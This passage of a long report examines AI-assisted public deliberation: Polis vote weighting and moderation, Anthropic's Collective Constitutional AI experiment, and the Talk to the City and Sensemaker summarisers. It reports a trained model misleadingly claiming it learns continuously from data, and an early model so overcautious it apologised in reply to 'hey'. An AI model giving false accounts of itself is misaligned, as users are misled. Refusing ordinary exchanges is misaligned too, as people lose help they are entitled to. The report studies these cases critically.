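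Which statements people see also affects the result. In conversations with a long, growing list, the median participant voted on about 15% of the statements available. Polis picks the next statement at random, but gives better odds to those that are new, that separate the groups, or that have drawn few passes and many agree votes. The developers weight statements this way to make good use of people's time and help consensus emerge. Gelauff calculates that a statement with ten agree votes and no other votes is 121 times as likely to be shown as one with ten disagree votes, if they separate the groups equally well. A statement whose first ten voters happen to disagree with it may therefore rarely be shown to people who would have agreed.

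Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug switched off the weighting the developers had published, so every statement had the same chance of appearing. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from this period with earlier ones to find out how much the weighting affects agreement.

Organisers also influence conversations through moderation. In about half of the conversations whose moderation setting is known, they had to approve a statement before anyone else could vote on it, and its author never learned whether it had been approved. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* says the developers had seen moderators remove reasonable statements that challenged the premise of the prompt. The developers have changed their advice and now recommend removing only abuse and letting the software deal with duplicates.

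Duplicate statements can distort the map. Ten rewordings of one idea fill ten columns of the table, so principal components analysis gives that idea more weight than one stated once. The developers acknowledge that people could exploit this to keep a divisive issue at the centre of a conversation. They propose giving less weight to statements that closely resemble others.

### What agreement on short statements is worth

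Agreement is common on Polis. In Gelauff's collection, about 82% of the statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. Support from both sides is therefore not surprising by itself, and the important question is whether carrying out the statement would require anyone to do something.

A platitude that nobody could reject scores close to 1, while a specific proposal with clear drawbacks will usually score lower. In the developers' 2023 experiments, Anthropic's Claude drafted new consensus statements from a summary of a conversation in an American town, including "Compromise and understanding can go a long way." The developers wrote that the drafts captured the typical tone and style of consensus statements in real conversations. They meant this as praise for the model, but it suggests that real consensus statements are often bland.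 The Uber conversation, however, produced consensus on compulsory insurance, a specific rule that costs somebody money. Organisers can make specific consensus statements more likely by seeding the conversation with statements that mention a drawback, for example that companies should test chatbots with children "even if this delays their release".

Short statements can also hide a conflict because they leave out people's reasons. Two people may agree that AI companies should publish their training data, one to protect artists and the other to help smaller competitors. Polis records only their agreement, even though they would disagree about a proposal to make companies pay for the data.

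In *Computing consensus*, the linguistic anthropologist Connor (2026) argues that Polis's developers have redefined consensus, from something people reach by talking to something a computer finds in a pattern of votes. She calls the results "illusions of consensus". One of her examples is a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told her that Polis had identified consensus among statements with no substantive connection to each other.

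This complaint is fair, because Polis scores each statement separately. The same participants could agree that governments should test every chatbot before release and that new rules should never delay a useful product, and both statements could top the list without anyone having to choose between them. Small and colleagues concede that Polis is poor at ranking options, and they planned to let participants mark the statements that matter most to them. Connor's case would be stronger with more evidence from participants. She relies mainly on public statements by the developers and journalists, and the Dutch association is a single example.

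The developers left out replies on purpose. Small and colleagues argue that threads let individuals drag a discussion off topic, and vTaiwan's organisers wanted to avoid moderating long, nested arguments. The developers sometimes make modest claims for the tool. *Polis*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, calls it a technology for survey research. In the slides *Pol.is & The Computational Democracy Project*, Megill (2023), one of the founders, describes it as an input to deliberative processes.

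This defence is good when a discussion follows, as in Taiwan, but poor when organisers turn the list straight into rules, because most participants barely weigh reasons on Polis. A Deliberative Poll takes a weekend, whereas Gelauff found that the median first visit to Polis lasted about four minutes. Gelauff also found that only 8.5% of participants returned, though the true figure may be higher because the software can mistake a returning participant for a new one.

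In the one randomised test that Gelauff cites, from 2024, Venkat showed summaries from Polis and other methods to a nationally representative sample. Participants felt better represented by a summary from a method based on social choice theory than by the Polis summary. The result does not show whether a policy based on either summary would be better.

### Adding language models

The developers avoided language software when they began work on Polis in 2012 because they thought it too crude for short comments. In 2023 they worked with researchers at Anthropic to test what large language models could add. They used a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents had discussed how to improve the area.

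| Task | What the developers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting statements by topic | Claude grouped the statements | Matched what the developers expected from their own analysis |
| Summarising | Claude summarised small batches, then the whole conversation at once | Agreed with manual analysis; the single pass gave more detail |
| Writing consensus statements | Claude drafted them from a summary | No participants voted on the drafts |
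| Predicting missing votes | A model saw a participant's earlier votes and predicted another | Predicted probabilities closely matched how often people agreed |
| Moderating | Proposal only: flag possible abuse for a person to check | Untested |
| Choosing which statement to show next | Proposal only: show those whose votes are hardest to predict | Untested |

Automated summaries would save the most work, since a usable report on a Polis conversation takes dozens of hours of human analysis. But the developers did their own evaluation of the summaries and did not publish an error rate. They proposed asking participants to correct the summaries, and using a model to flag the statements that a summary represents worst. This would help with omissions, the most likely harm to minority views.

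Vote prediction is the only task with a statistical test of accuracy. The developers found the model's predictions "nearly perfectly" calibrated. If a calibrated model gives a 90% chance of agreement for each of 100 votes, about 90 of them should be votes to agree. A model that predicted the town's average for every participant would also be calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't show that a model can predict how individuals differ. But this model was at least 90% confident in most cases and still calibrated, so it was distinguishing between participants.

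Good predictions would fill the gaps in the table better than averages, which treat everyone who missed a statement as identical. They would also let Polis show different people different statements without distorting the totals. But a model may predict what is typical of people with similar views, making participants with an unusual mix of opinions look more conventional than they are. The groups might then look more clearly defined than they are. The test covered only one conversation, mostly about familiar local and national issues. Opinions on AI rules are newer and less settled, so predictions about them may be worse.

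The developers also had Claude vote on the Bowling Green statements. Its votes differed from both opinion groups' votes but were closer to those of the more socially progressive group, and the difference was statistically significant. Claude also passed less often than that group did, even though it lacked residents' experience of the town. A model with this leaning could favour one group's framing when it summarises the other, which is why the developers want people to check its work.

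They firmly reject using predictions in place of participants, for reasons of ethics and accuracy. They suggest publishing the real and predicted vote counts side by side. They accept simulated conversations for testing software and training facilitators, as long as nobody treats the output as public opinion.

It is less clear how much of this has reached organisers. Megill launched Polis 2.0 at the TICTeC conference in June 2025, according to mySociety's *Q&A for ‘Tech for deliberation and participation’ TICTeC 2025 session*. In an article published in August 2026, Connor says that Polis does not currently use language models and that the developers are still experimenting with them. The standard tool probably still runs on votes alone. Organisers can already pass the statements to a separate program, such as the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, which processed Polis data from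 Recursive Public, a pilot on priorities for AI.

Agora and Voxit, two platforms modelled on Polis, had stopped using its grouping software by August 2026, and Agora lets participants choose which statements to vote on. Two organisers who say they used a tool like Polis may therefore have collected and grouped votes differently. Others can check which statements the groups shared only if the organisers publish the votes, settings and software version.

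## How Anthropic trained a model on rules the public chose

Collective Constitutional AI used votes from Polis to train a model. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) was drawn to Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, because it steers a model with written principles, which the public can oversee more easily than ordinary training data. Between the vote and the finished model, staff at CIP and Anthropic made about a dozen judgement calls that affected the result. They published a list of these, along with the votes and the code, so outsiders can trace what happened to the public's words.

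### Recruiting and screening

PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 US adults balanced by age, gender, income and region. Its tools could not balance the sample by race. Huang and colleagues had considered recruiting through social media advertisements, their own contacts or groups such as Black in AI, but chose a national sample as a manageable first step.

Two multiple-choice questions then screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. One asked what people had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and the other asked which news they had read in the past four months. Only those who ticked generative AI both times could take part. In pilots without this filter, people submitted off-topic or garbled statements, and attempts to explain the subject didn't solve the problem.

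Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since most Americans (58%) had heard of ChatGPT. This is a weak defence, because even a filter that admitted all of those people would have excluded about two in five adults, and many people who had heard of ChatGPT had not both read and talked about it, as the filter required. The sample matches the country on four traits, but it represents Americans who were already following AI.

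### Votes, seeds and moderation

Participants used a modified version of Polis that let them add a statement only after voting on 30 others, which reduced duplicates and nonsense entries. They could open a list of frequently asked questions, but they didn't talk with each other or see examples of a chatbot's answers. Huang and colleagues suggest adding both to improve the process.

The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people averages 38. The lower figure may come from mistakenly dividing by the 1,127 submitted statements, which gives 34. Either way, a typical participant voted on no more than about a seventh of the 275 statements that passed moderation.

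Staff opened the conversation with 21 seed statements, because people in pilots without them were confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the exercise. Seven of the seeds came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, because the public added many statements and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

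The final list gives some reason for doubt. At least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in it, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants might well have written them anyway, since some are obvious, such as that a chatbot shouldn't be racist. Seeds asking the AI to support democracy, to put marginalised communities first or to protect free speech even for offensive content did not make the list, so participants did not simply accept everything they were shown.

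The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria agreed in advance. It removed about three-quarters of the statements as duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible. Moderators reworded statements instead of removing them where they could, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users". They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. But a company could build a chatbot that reports illegal activity, and many users would want a say in that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree with their decisions, and anyone can use the published data to compare the list before and after moderation.

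### Cutting the list to 95 ideas

Polis divided the voters into two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. These add up to more than 1,002 because they include participants whom staff later removed as invalid. Staff ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the estimated agreement in each group.

The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. There was no single correct cut-off, and Huang and colleagues chose theirs to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in that document, then accepted the highest-scoring public statements until the public list also held 95 ideas, which put the threshold at 0.723. With two groups, a statement scores 0.723 if about 85% of each group agrees, or if one group is unanimous and about 72% of the other agrees.

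The researchers defend the choice on the grounds that Anthropic's training method had worked with a list of that length and that two lists of similar size make for a fairer comparison. The drawback is that the length of a company document determined how much public support a rule needed. A statement with the median score, which corresponds to about 84% agreement in both groups, narrowly missed being included.

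Matching the length may not have been necessary. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on all 58 of Anthropic's principles and another on only 15 of them. The model trained on 15 did better on two of three safety tests and slightly worse on the third.

Huang and colleagues also measured polarisation. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed. This does not establish their suggestion that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides", because they did not break the votes down by demographic traits, partly to protect privacy, and Gelauff found that most statements on Polis draw more agreement than disagreement anyway.

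Some of the disagreement that did appear was over seed statements, which the organisers wrote to start the discussion. Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that failed because the opinion groups split over them, and both were seed statements. One puts the common good above individual preferences, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

### Merging and rewording

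Staff next merged statements that expressed the same idea. Three people did this separately and settled their differences by consensus. Staff didn't know how the training method would handle a long, repetitive list, and they worried that repetition would give an idea extra weight just because the people who proposed it hadn't seen one another's statements. They say keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and they aren't sure they made the right choice.

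Constitutional AI draws principles at random during training, so an idea that appears in five principles has five times the influence of one that appears once. Staff merged nine public statements about keeping humans in charge of AI into five of the public list's 75 principles. Anthropic's own list kept its repetitions. Nearly all of its last 15 principles, about a quarter of the total, concern an AI's own ambitions or the long-run danger to humanity. Staff also merged the public list unevenly, leaving several principles on truthfulness that differ only slightly in wording.

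Finally, staff rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They had asked the public for plain rules because these felt more natural to write. They considered quoting each statement unchanged inside a fixed template, but kept to the style they knew worked in training.

The edits are small, but they turn prohibitions into comparisons. Several participants said that AI should never control or rule humans. The finished principle favors the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", even if both candidates are overbearing.

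Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting 75 principles beside the company's 58. Staff clearly didn't edit the public's ideas much, since the public's list includes principles favouring the response that is "least scary", the one that is "more convenient" and the one with "the least jealousy towards humans".

### How the principles become training

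The older way to teach a chatbot values is to have people choose between pairs of responses, thousands of times, and train the model on their choices. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, point out that this leaves the values unstated and passes on the biases of whoever made the choices. Constitutional AI gives most of this work to a model that follows written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two phases, one of rewriting and one of judging, which break down into four steps:

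1. The model answers a set of prompts, including many that invite harmful replies.
2. A copy of the model criticises each reply in the light of one principle, drawn at random, and the reply is revised to meet the criticism. The developers train a new model on the revised replies, together with some ordinary helpful ones.
3. The new model writes two replies to each prompt. A judge, which is also a language model, picks the reply that better fits another randomly drawn principle.
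4. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which reply the judge would prefer. They then train the chatbot by trial and error to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

The judge applies one principle at a time, so it never weighs one against another. The constitution also controls only part of the training. Both models that Anthropic compared learned helpfulness from the same human choices, and Anthropic used the principles with prompts meant to teach harmlessness.

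Anthropic used the same prompts for the public's principles as for its own. Huang and colleagues call this "likely a mistake", which they noticed too late to fix. Some public principles had little to do with the prompts. For example, a prompt might ask for help with a burglary while the judge draws the principle about being accessible to people with disabilities. Neither reply is likely to mention disability, so the judge's choice would reveal little about what the public wanted.

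Staff also had to balance harmlessness against helpfulness. The first versions of both models were so cautious that one answered "hey" by apologizing for its earlier harmful responses. Staff reduced the weight of the harmlessness data, using human evaluations as a guide, until the models became tolerable. Participants had not voted on this balance, though it probably affects a user's experience more than any single principle. Huang and colleagues doubt that they could have trained the models without close help from the method's original developers, which is discouraging for a city or charity that wants to try the same thing.

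### How the two constitutions differ

Two people labelled each principle with a word or two, compared the lists, and found that about half of the concepts overlapped. Both lists include principles against racism, cruelty, threats and invasions of privacy.

The public's list puts more emphasis than Anthropic's on impartiality, with principles on giving balanced information, favouring facts over opinions and presenting all sides of a situation. It also puts more emphasis on accessibility, including clear, concise answers and consideration for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's list concentrates on behaviour to avoid. Anthropic drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas the public mostly used its own words, though one principle came from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

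Anthropic's list contains three principles against giving the impression of medical, legal or financial expertise, and one that favours replies suitable for children. The public's list has no close match for these. A seed statement that the AI shouldn't act as if it were giving official medical or legal advice didn't make the final list, and neither did a separate proposal that AI should give no advice at all. On professional advice, the public seems to have wanted a less cautious chatbot than Anthropic did.

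### How the two models differ

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its smaller commercial model at the time. Their training differed only in the constitution and used the same random seeds. Huang and colleagues call the two models the public model and the standard model. They also tested Claude Instant 1.2 itself to check that the training had worked.

| Test | Claude Instant 1.2 | Standard model | Public model |
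|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), % correct | 73.2 | 72.4 | 72.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 86.4 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 0 (reference) | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 6.0 ± 9.1 |
| "Harmfulness", Elo score | 0 (reference) | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules made no real difference to the models' abilities, though a company might have feared that rules from outsiders would damage its product.

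An Elo score rates competitors by their results in head-to-head contests, as in chess. Paid raters talked to two models at once and picked the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. They found the public and standard models about equally helpful.

The paper reports its harmlessness result inconsistently. The last row of the table is labelled "harmfulness", so the standard model's 22 points would mean that raters found it more harmful than the public model. The text presents the same numbers as harmlessness scores, which would make the standard model safer. It calls the gap "only just statistically significant", then says that people found the standard model slightly more helpful, in a sentence that is supposed to be about harmlessness. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues report that the models performed equally on both measures. Either way, the gap is small, since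 a 22-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53 contests in 100.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks the information to answer. For example, a model might read about an old man and a young man and have to say which was forgetful, without any evidence. The public model was less biased than the standard model on all nine social dimensions, and less biased than Claude Instant on six. The gap was widest for disability and physical appearance.

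Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the result on disability. It can't explain the result on physical appearance, which no public principle mentions. Rules about sticking to facts may also have made the public model more likely to say that it couldn't tell, which is the right answer when information is missing. Anthropic also trained only one model on each constitution, and a second pair might have differed by a little more or less. In a December 2023 policy memo on this work, Anthropic told policymakers that public input can make "meaningful and positive differences" to a model's behaviour. Its announcement two months earlier had described only a "clear but small difference" in bias.

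The OpinionQA test asks a model questions from American opinion surveys and measures how closely its answers match those of different groups. The public model's answers matched those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the standard model's did. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. Huang and colleagues think the public model scored lower because it declined more often to give an opinion, as one would expect from its principles on impartiality.

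A constitution written by Americans produced a model that answers less like Americans. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people can hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot not to discuss politics. But "representing the public" can mean either following the public's rules or sharing its opinions, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other.

Two of the researchers also read both constitutions and wrote prompts intended to bring out differences between the models. The examples show how the principles can affect answers, but not how often they do. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it wasn't, while the standard model said it had no view. Asked whether to legalise murder, the public model argued against it, while the standard model refused to discuss it. The public model's answers seem better in these cases.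 But it also refused to tell a scary story about death, probably because one of its principles favoured the least scary response, while the standard model wrote one.

### Whether the model follows its rules

None of these tests measures whether the public model obeys the public constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In the closest test, they asked the models whether they agreed with certain principles, and the public model tended to agree with those in its own constitution. This is weak evidence of obedience, because a model can endorse a rule and then break it.

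Kyrychenko and colleagues tested how well models follow each principle of a constitution, using Anthropic's constitution rather than the public's. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with a simpler method that omits the criticism and revision stage. Each trained model and the untrained baseline answered 300 prompts, and a separate copy of Llama judged which response better fitted each of the 58 principles. A score of 0.5 means training made no difference.

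The model trained on the full list averaged 0.455, so by this measure training on the constitution made the model slightly worse at following it. Its scores varied widely by principle. It scored 0.627 on avoiding aggression and 0.620 on medical caution, but only 0.257 on giving a friendly response. It generally did better on principles about what to avoid than on abstract, positive ones.

This matters for the public's list, which favours positive principles and includes one on being "most friendly". Kyrychenko and colleagues found that positively framed principles match people's choices between responses better than negative ones do, so the public may have chosen the kind of rule that people like but that is hard to teach. Their evidence is limited, because the trained models did become safer on standard tests, the judge was itself a small model, and Anthropic's full method might work better.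 For examples of public opinion in another part of their work, Kyrychenko and colleagues used the participants' original statements instead of the finished public constitution, which researchers had modified.

The public's principles can also conflict. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left any trade-offs to the model. In one of their examples, the public model was asked whether it could learn new things, and it answered that it learns continuously and gets smarter with more data. This matches a public principle in favour of showing "learning from mistakes and improvement", but it is misleading, since a chatbot of this kind doesn't change between training runs, and several other public principles call for the truth. The standard model answered accurately. People would presumably have put truth first if asked, but Polis provides no way to ask them to rank principles.

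Nobody found out whether the public would approve of the trained model, either. Huang and colleagues didn't take it back to the 1,002 participants, and the raters who compared the models were paid workers supplied by the company Surge AI. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) partly addresses this gap. It builds constitutions from the reasons people give for their choices, and it asked 101 people which constitution they preferred, for themselves and for the US population. This tests approval of the document rather than of a chatbot that follows it, and people who like a principle about avoiding scary responses may be annoyed when the chatbot won't write a ghost story.

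### Majority rule and recorded dissent

Legal scholars have mostly welcomed the experiment's aims but questioned its authority. Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that a company that writes a constitution alone asks everyone to trust it with political choices, and that only public deliberation can make the constitution legitimate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees the public model's good results as a path towards more democratic training, but objects that the method amounts to majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern people who rejected them.

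The consensus score addresses part of this objection, since a statement needed strong support in both opinion groups, not just an overall majority. But it doesn't help people who disagree with most of their own group. For a statement at the cut-off, about 15% of each group hadn't agreed with it, and the final text doesn't record their views.

Beltoft and colleagues want the text to preserve such disagreements. Their proposal for national AI models, which uses Denmark as the example, marks every provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision has a main version and one or more minority versions, all with equal standing. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to a recognisable group of people and concerns values, not facts that evidence could settle. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question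 open until the model is in use, for instance when the laws of two countries conflict.

Under this scheme, the two statements about individual liberty and the common good might have entered the constitution as a contested pair, if people were still divided after a proper discussion. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model could then describe both positions, use one by default and offer the other as a setting, or hand the question to a person. Anthropic would have to change its method to do any of this, because its judge picks whichever response better fits one principle.

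Beltoft and colleagues also object to developers writing a constitution once and fixing it at training time. They propose that a deliberative body revise it regularly and take proposals from citizens. In their computer simulation, the constitution stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats on that body. The result depends heavily on who holds those seats, and the simulation can't show how to select such a body.

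They also ask designers to state how much power participants have, from consultation, which creates no obligation to act, to binding control. Anthropic's instructions told participants that it would use the rules to "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that the AI would be widely used. But it trained two research models, which it kept small to save time and computing costs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers this and similar efforts, concludes that AI companies have explored them without meaningfully adopting them.

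## How Talk to the City summarises thousands of comments

Staff could merge and reword the American public's chatbot rules by hand because only 275 statements passed moderation. A consultation that records meetings or accepts long written comments produces far more text, and people can't easily vote on most of it. Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, uses a language model to read, sort and merge this text. It accepts spreadsheets of comments, Polis results and interview transcripts. Unlike Polis, which groups people who vote alike, it groups similar ideas.

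### From comments to a report

Two of the tool's developers, Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, describe four steps:

1. Finding topics. A language model reads all the comments and lists the topics, each divided into subtopics.
2. Extracting claims. The model writes out the main claims in each comment and files every claim under a subtopic, along with the passage it came from.
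3. Merging duplicates. The model compares the claims within each subtopic, combines those that mean the same thing, and keeps all the passages behind them.
4. Producing the report. The software sorts topics by number of claims and builds a web page with summaries and charts. Readers can go from a claim to the speaker's own words, or to a video clip if the organisers filmed the interview.

An earlier version, which the Institute used in 2023, extracted the claims first. It converted each claim into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm grouped the claims whose numbers were close. The language model then named the groups. In the newer version, the model decides on the topics before it extracts any claims, so a comment that fits none of them may be left out.

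Suppose five people answer the question "How should hospitals use chatbots?"

| Comment | Claim the model extracts | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Our ward's chatbot gave the wrong dose. Test them first." | Hospitals should test chatbots before use | The incident |
| Ben: "Test them, but not for years. My mother waited eight months for a diagnosis." | Hospitals should test chatbots before use | The limit on delay |
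| Chloe: "Tell patients when a chatbot is answering." | Hospitals should tell patients when they are talking to a chatbot | Nothing |
| Dev: "I hang up if I can't tell whether it's a machine." | Hospitals should tell patients when they are talking to a chatbot | Dev didn't ask for a rule |
| Ella: "I'm deaf. With the chatbot I can book without asking my daughter to phone." | Chatbots make booking convenient | Her independence |

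If the organiser allows only two topics, the model will probably choose safety and openness, because four of the five comments are about them. Ella's comment then goes under the wrong heading or disappears. The merging step combines Ana's and Ben's claims into one claim with two supporters, although they might well disagree about a three-year trial. The final summary could state that participants want hospitals to test chatbots and identify them clearly. This describes the majority fairly, but an official who read only the summary would not learn that a chatbot had helped a deaf patient.

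Real reports have contained similar errors. In one version of a Taiwanese report, the model wrote that technology might reduce how often caregivers visit hospital. One comment behind this claim asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer visits by patients, and another asked whether fewer people would need to accompany them. In a project with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan, one woman said she found no housing after leaving prison, so she moved into an abandoned house and repaired it over several years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. The model identified better access to housing as a theme, but no version of the report quoted her story to support it.

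Wording can also cause problems when a summary's meaning is accurate. The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), which summarises the tool's design and limits, notes that the model used the word "convict" in the Michigan report, against the community's norms. Turan and McKenzie also worry that, because developers train models to avoid offensive language, the models may distort opinions that many people consider immoral.

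Organisers can edit the instructions at every step to change the number of topics, suggest themes, set the length of quotations and decide how readily the model merges claims. In the hospital example, a third topic would have made room for Ella, and stricter merging rules would have kept Ben's claim separate. Rerunning a report is cheap, since the Institute put the cost at usually under $10 for about 100 paragraph-long responses. But organisers who try several settings can also pick the report they like best, so they should publish the instructions with the result.

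### The Recursive Public pilot

In 2023 the Institute used the tool on AI policy in a pilot with Chatham House, a British think tank, and vTaiwan. OpenAI funded the pilot under its grant programme. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones et al., 2023) describes how the team collected views on Polis and then used language models to summarise them. In the paper, "recursive" means that the results of one discussion feed into the next, so that the public can keep revising its priorities as AI changes.

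The team recruited through newsletters, social media and personal contacts. Its three groups add up to 1,067 people, though Devine and colleagues put participation in the online consultations at "700+". Members of the international group came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK and 52% worked in or around AI. The organisers defend this by saying that vTaiwan's model aims to involve the main stakeholders and doesn't need a representative sample.

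| Group | Question | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International (528 people) | What are the priorities for governing AI? | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Young people (327) | Should AI adapt to local culture and law on human rights? | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| Taiwan (212) | The same question | 75 | 43 | 2 |

Devine and colleagues conclude that people agree on broad priorities but may disagree when a question becomes specific. The figures are consistent with this, but the groups were also made up of different kinds of people. Agreement was far more common among the Taiwanese participants than among the young people, though both considered the same question.

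The team then mapped the international group's statements with Talk to the City. It first removed any statement with five or fewer votes, and any on which 75% or fewer of the voters gave the same answer, leaving 250. The tool sorted these into nine clusters. Devine and colleagues describe digital rights and conservation as areas of general agreement, and geopolitics and international governance as notably more divisive. But the 75% filter had already removed the statements that really split the participants, so "divisive" can only mean that a cluster had fewer statements on which 90% of voters gave the same answer.

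People still had to interpret the clusters. The tool generated the titles "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation" for two of them. An analyst read the statements and renamed the clusters "Conservationism", which covers the environmental cost of AI, and "Techno-environmentalism", which covers AI's use in protecting nature. Another cluster combined statements about democracy and cyber-security, and the analyst thought it probably contained two subjects. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could legitimately have drawn different conclusions.

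The team also asked Claude to summarise the young people's discussion, and reported that the result aligned strongly with its own analysts' summaries. But Claude's summary divides the statements into three themes with 86, 104 and 13 disagreements, or 203 in total, while one statement alone, that ChatGPT should answer questions on women's rights differently in different countries, drew 207. Either the theme totals are wrong or they count something that the report doesn't explain. Software can add up votes exactly, so there is no good reason to leave the counting to a language model.

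### Taiwan and Japan

Taiwan used Talk to the City in two sets of events in 2023. In August and September, a university team held workshops on generative AI in Taipei and Tainan for Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda). The team first gathered opinions on Polis and grouped them into six discussion themes, including data openness, intellectual property and education. The Institute turned the open data into an interactive report. moda's *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* records strong support in the Tainan round for compulsory labels on AI-generated work, and concern about whether workers or employers would gain from the labour AI saves.

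Most participants had volunteered after contributing to an earlier ideas competition, and designers were heavily over-represented. The ministry's report also questions how much a general discussion can achieve. It suggests that practical problems with AI need people with training or direct experience, and that future workshops should focus on one subject or occupation.

The Taiwan AI Academy ran a separate series, the AI Assembly, later that year. More than 400 people took part in five workshops on language models in Taiwan, medical data, data sharing, decentralised web technology and education. Organisers recorded over 2,000 opinions and analysed them with Talk to the City. The tool's report included topics for each workshop and some that cut across them, such as "Society and Culture". Turan and McKenzie argue that a human analyst might have kept to the official headings and missed these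 shared topics.

The report was very long, however. The model created the maximum of ten subtopics under a topic and separated "Workshop and Discussion" from "Workshop Experience". With fewer subtopics, it tended to combine ideas that only partly overlapped, as in the hospital visits example. Several users told the ministry and the Institute that the report explained the context of the discussion better than earlier tools such as Polis had, but they were not comparing it with a report by a skilled human analyst.

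In May 2024, users in Japan ran the AI Objectives Institute's tool on public comments about AI and copyright that the government's Agency for Cultural Affairs had collected. They wanted to show the range of arguments. As in any open consultation, the counts describe only the people who commented, and sorting topics by number of claims lets the most active commenters largely determine what readers see first. The tool also featured in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, and Nippon TV used it in a special election programme in which incumbent politicians answered questions live. In May 2024, the Institute described the tool as an alpha version, still under rapid development.

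### How Sensemaker differs

Google's technology incubator, Jigsaw, makes a similar summariser called Sensemaker. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, Sensemaker identifies topics, sorts statements into them, and summarises both the statements and the voting patterns. Organisers can supply the topics themselves or let the model find them. According to *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, also by Jigsaw, the tool produces a report within minutes that shows where participants agree.

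The main difference is that Talk to the City breaks comments into claims worded by the model, while Sensemaker sorts the participants' own statements and can put one statement under several topics. Ben's whole comment could therefore appear under both safety and waiting times. Sensemaker would also use votes on his statement, so a reader could learn how many people shared his concern about delay. Talk to the City can use votes too, but it can also work with comments alone, in which case it counts only the people who happened to raise a point as supporters.

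Sensemaker's approach suits short statements that participants have already voted on. A two-hour transcript has to be split into statements first, which Talk to the City does in its second step. Both tools use a language model to write the final summary, so both can lose minority views at that point.

Google is promoting Sensemaker to local governments. PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026) reports that Bowling Green, Kentucky, gathered input from 8,000 residents for a 25-year growth plan, and that Chattanooga, Riverside and Kitchener in Canada have similar projects. On 22 September 2026 Google announced support for a fund to bring in more cities, which pay nothing to run the tool. Jigsaw, however, offers the published code only as an insight into experimental methods, and other developers would have to adapt and support it themselves.

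### How faithful the summaries are

Invented claims seem to be rare. In the Michigan project, all 12 people interviewed checked the claims that GPT-4 had extracted from about eight hours of video. They flagged 26 of the 529 claims, or 4.9%. Seven of these were inaccurate, four were under the wrong topic, and the other 15 were duplicates or claims that people wanted removed for other reasons. Turan and McKenzie found no claims that the model had made up entirely. Half of the participants flagged nothing, while the others flagged between 3% and 14% of their claims, which may partly reflect how carefully each person read. Across the Institute's reports up to May 2024, as many as 10% of claims were redundant or misfiled.

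This check couldn't detect omissions, because participants reviewed only the claims that had reached the report. Omissions are probably the bigger problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared 18 language models' summaries of 3,000 opinions, from 300 Americans on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated, among other things, how well a summary represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how well a summary represents a given view.

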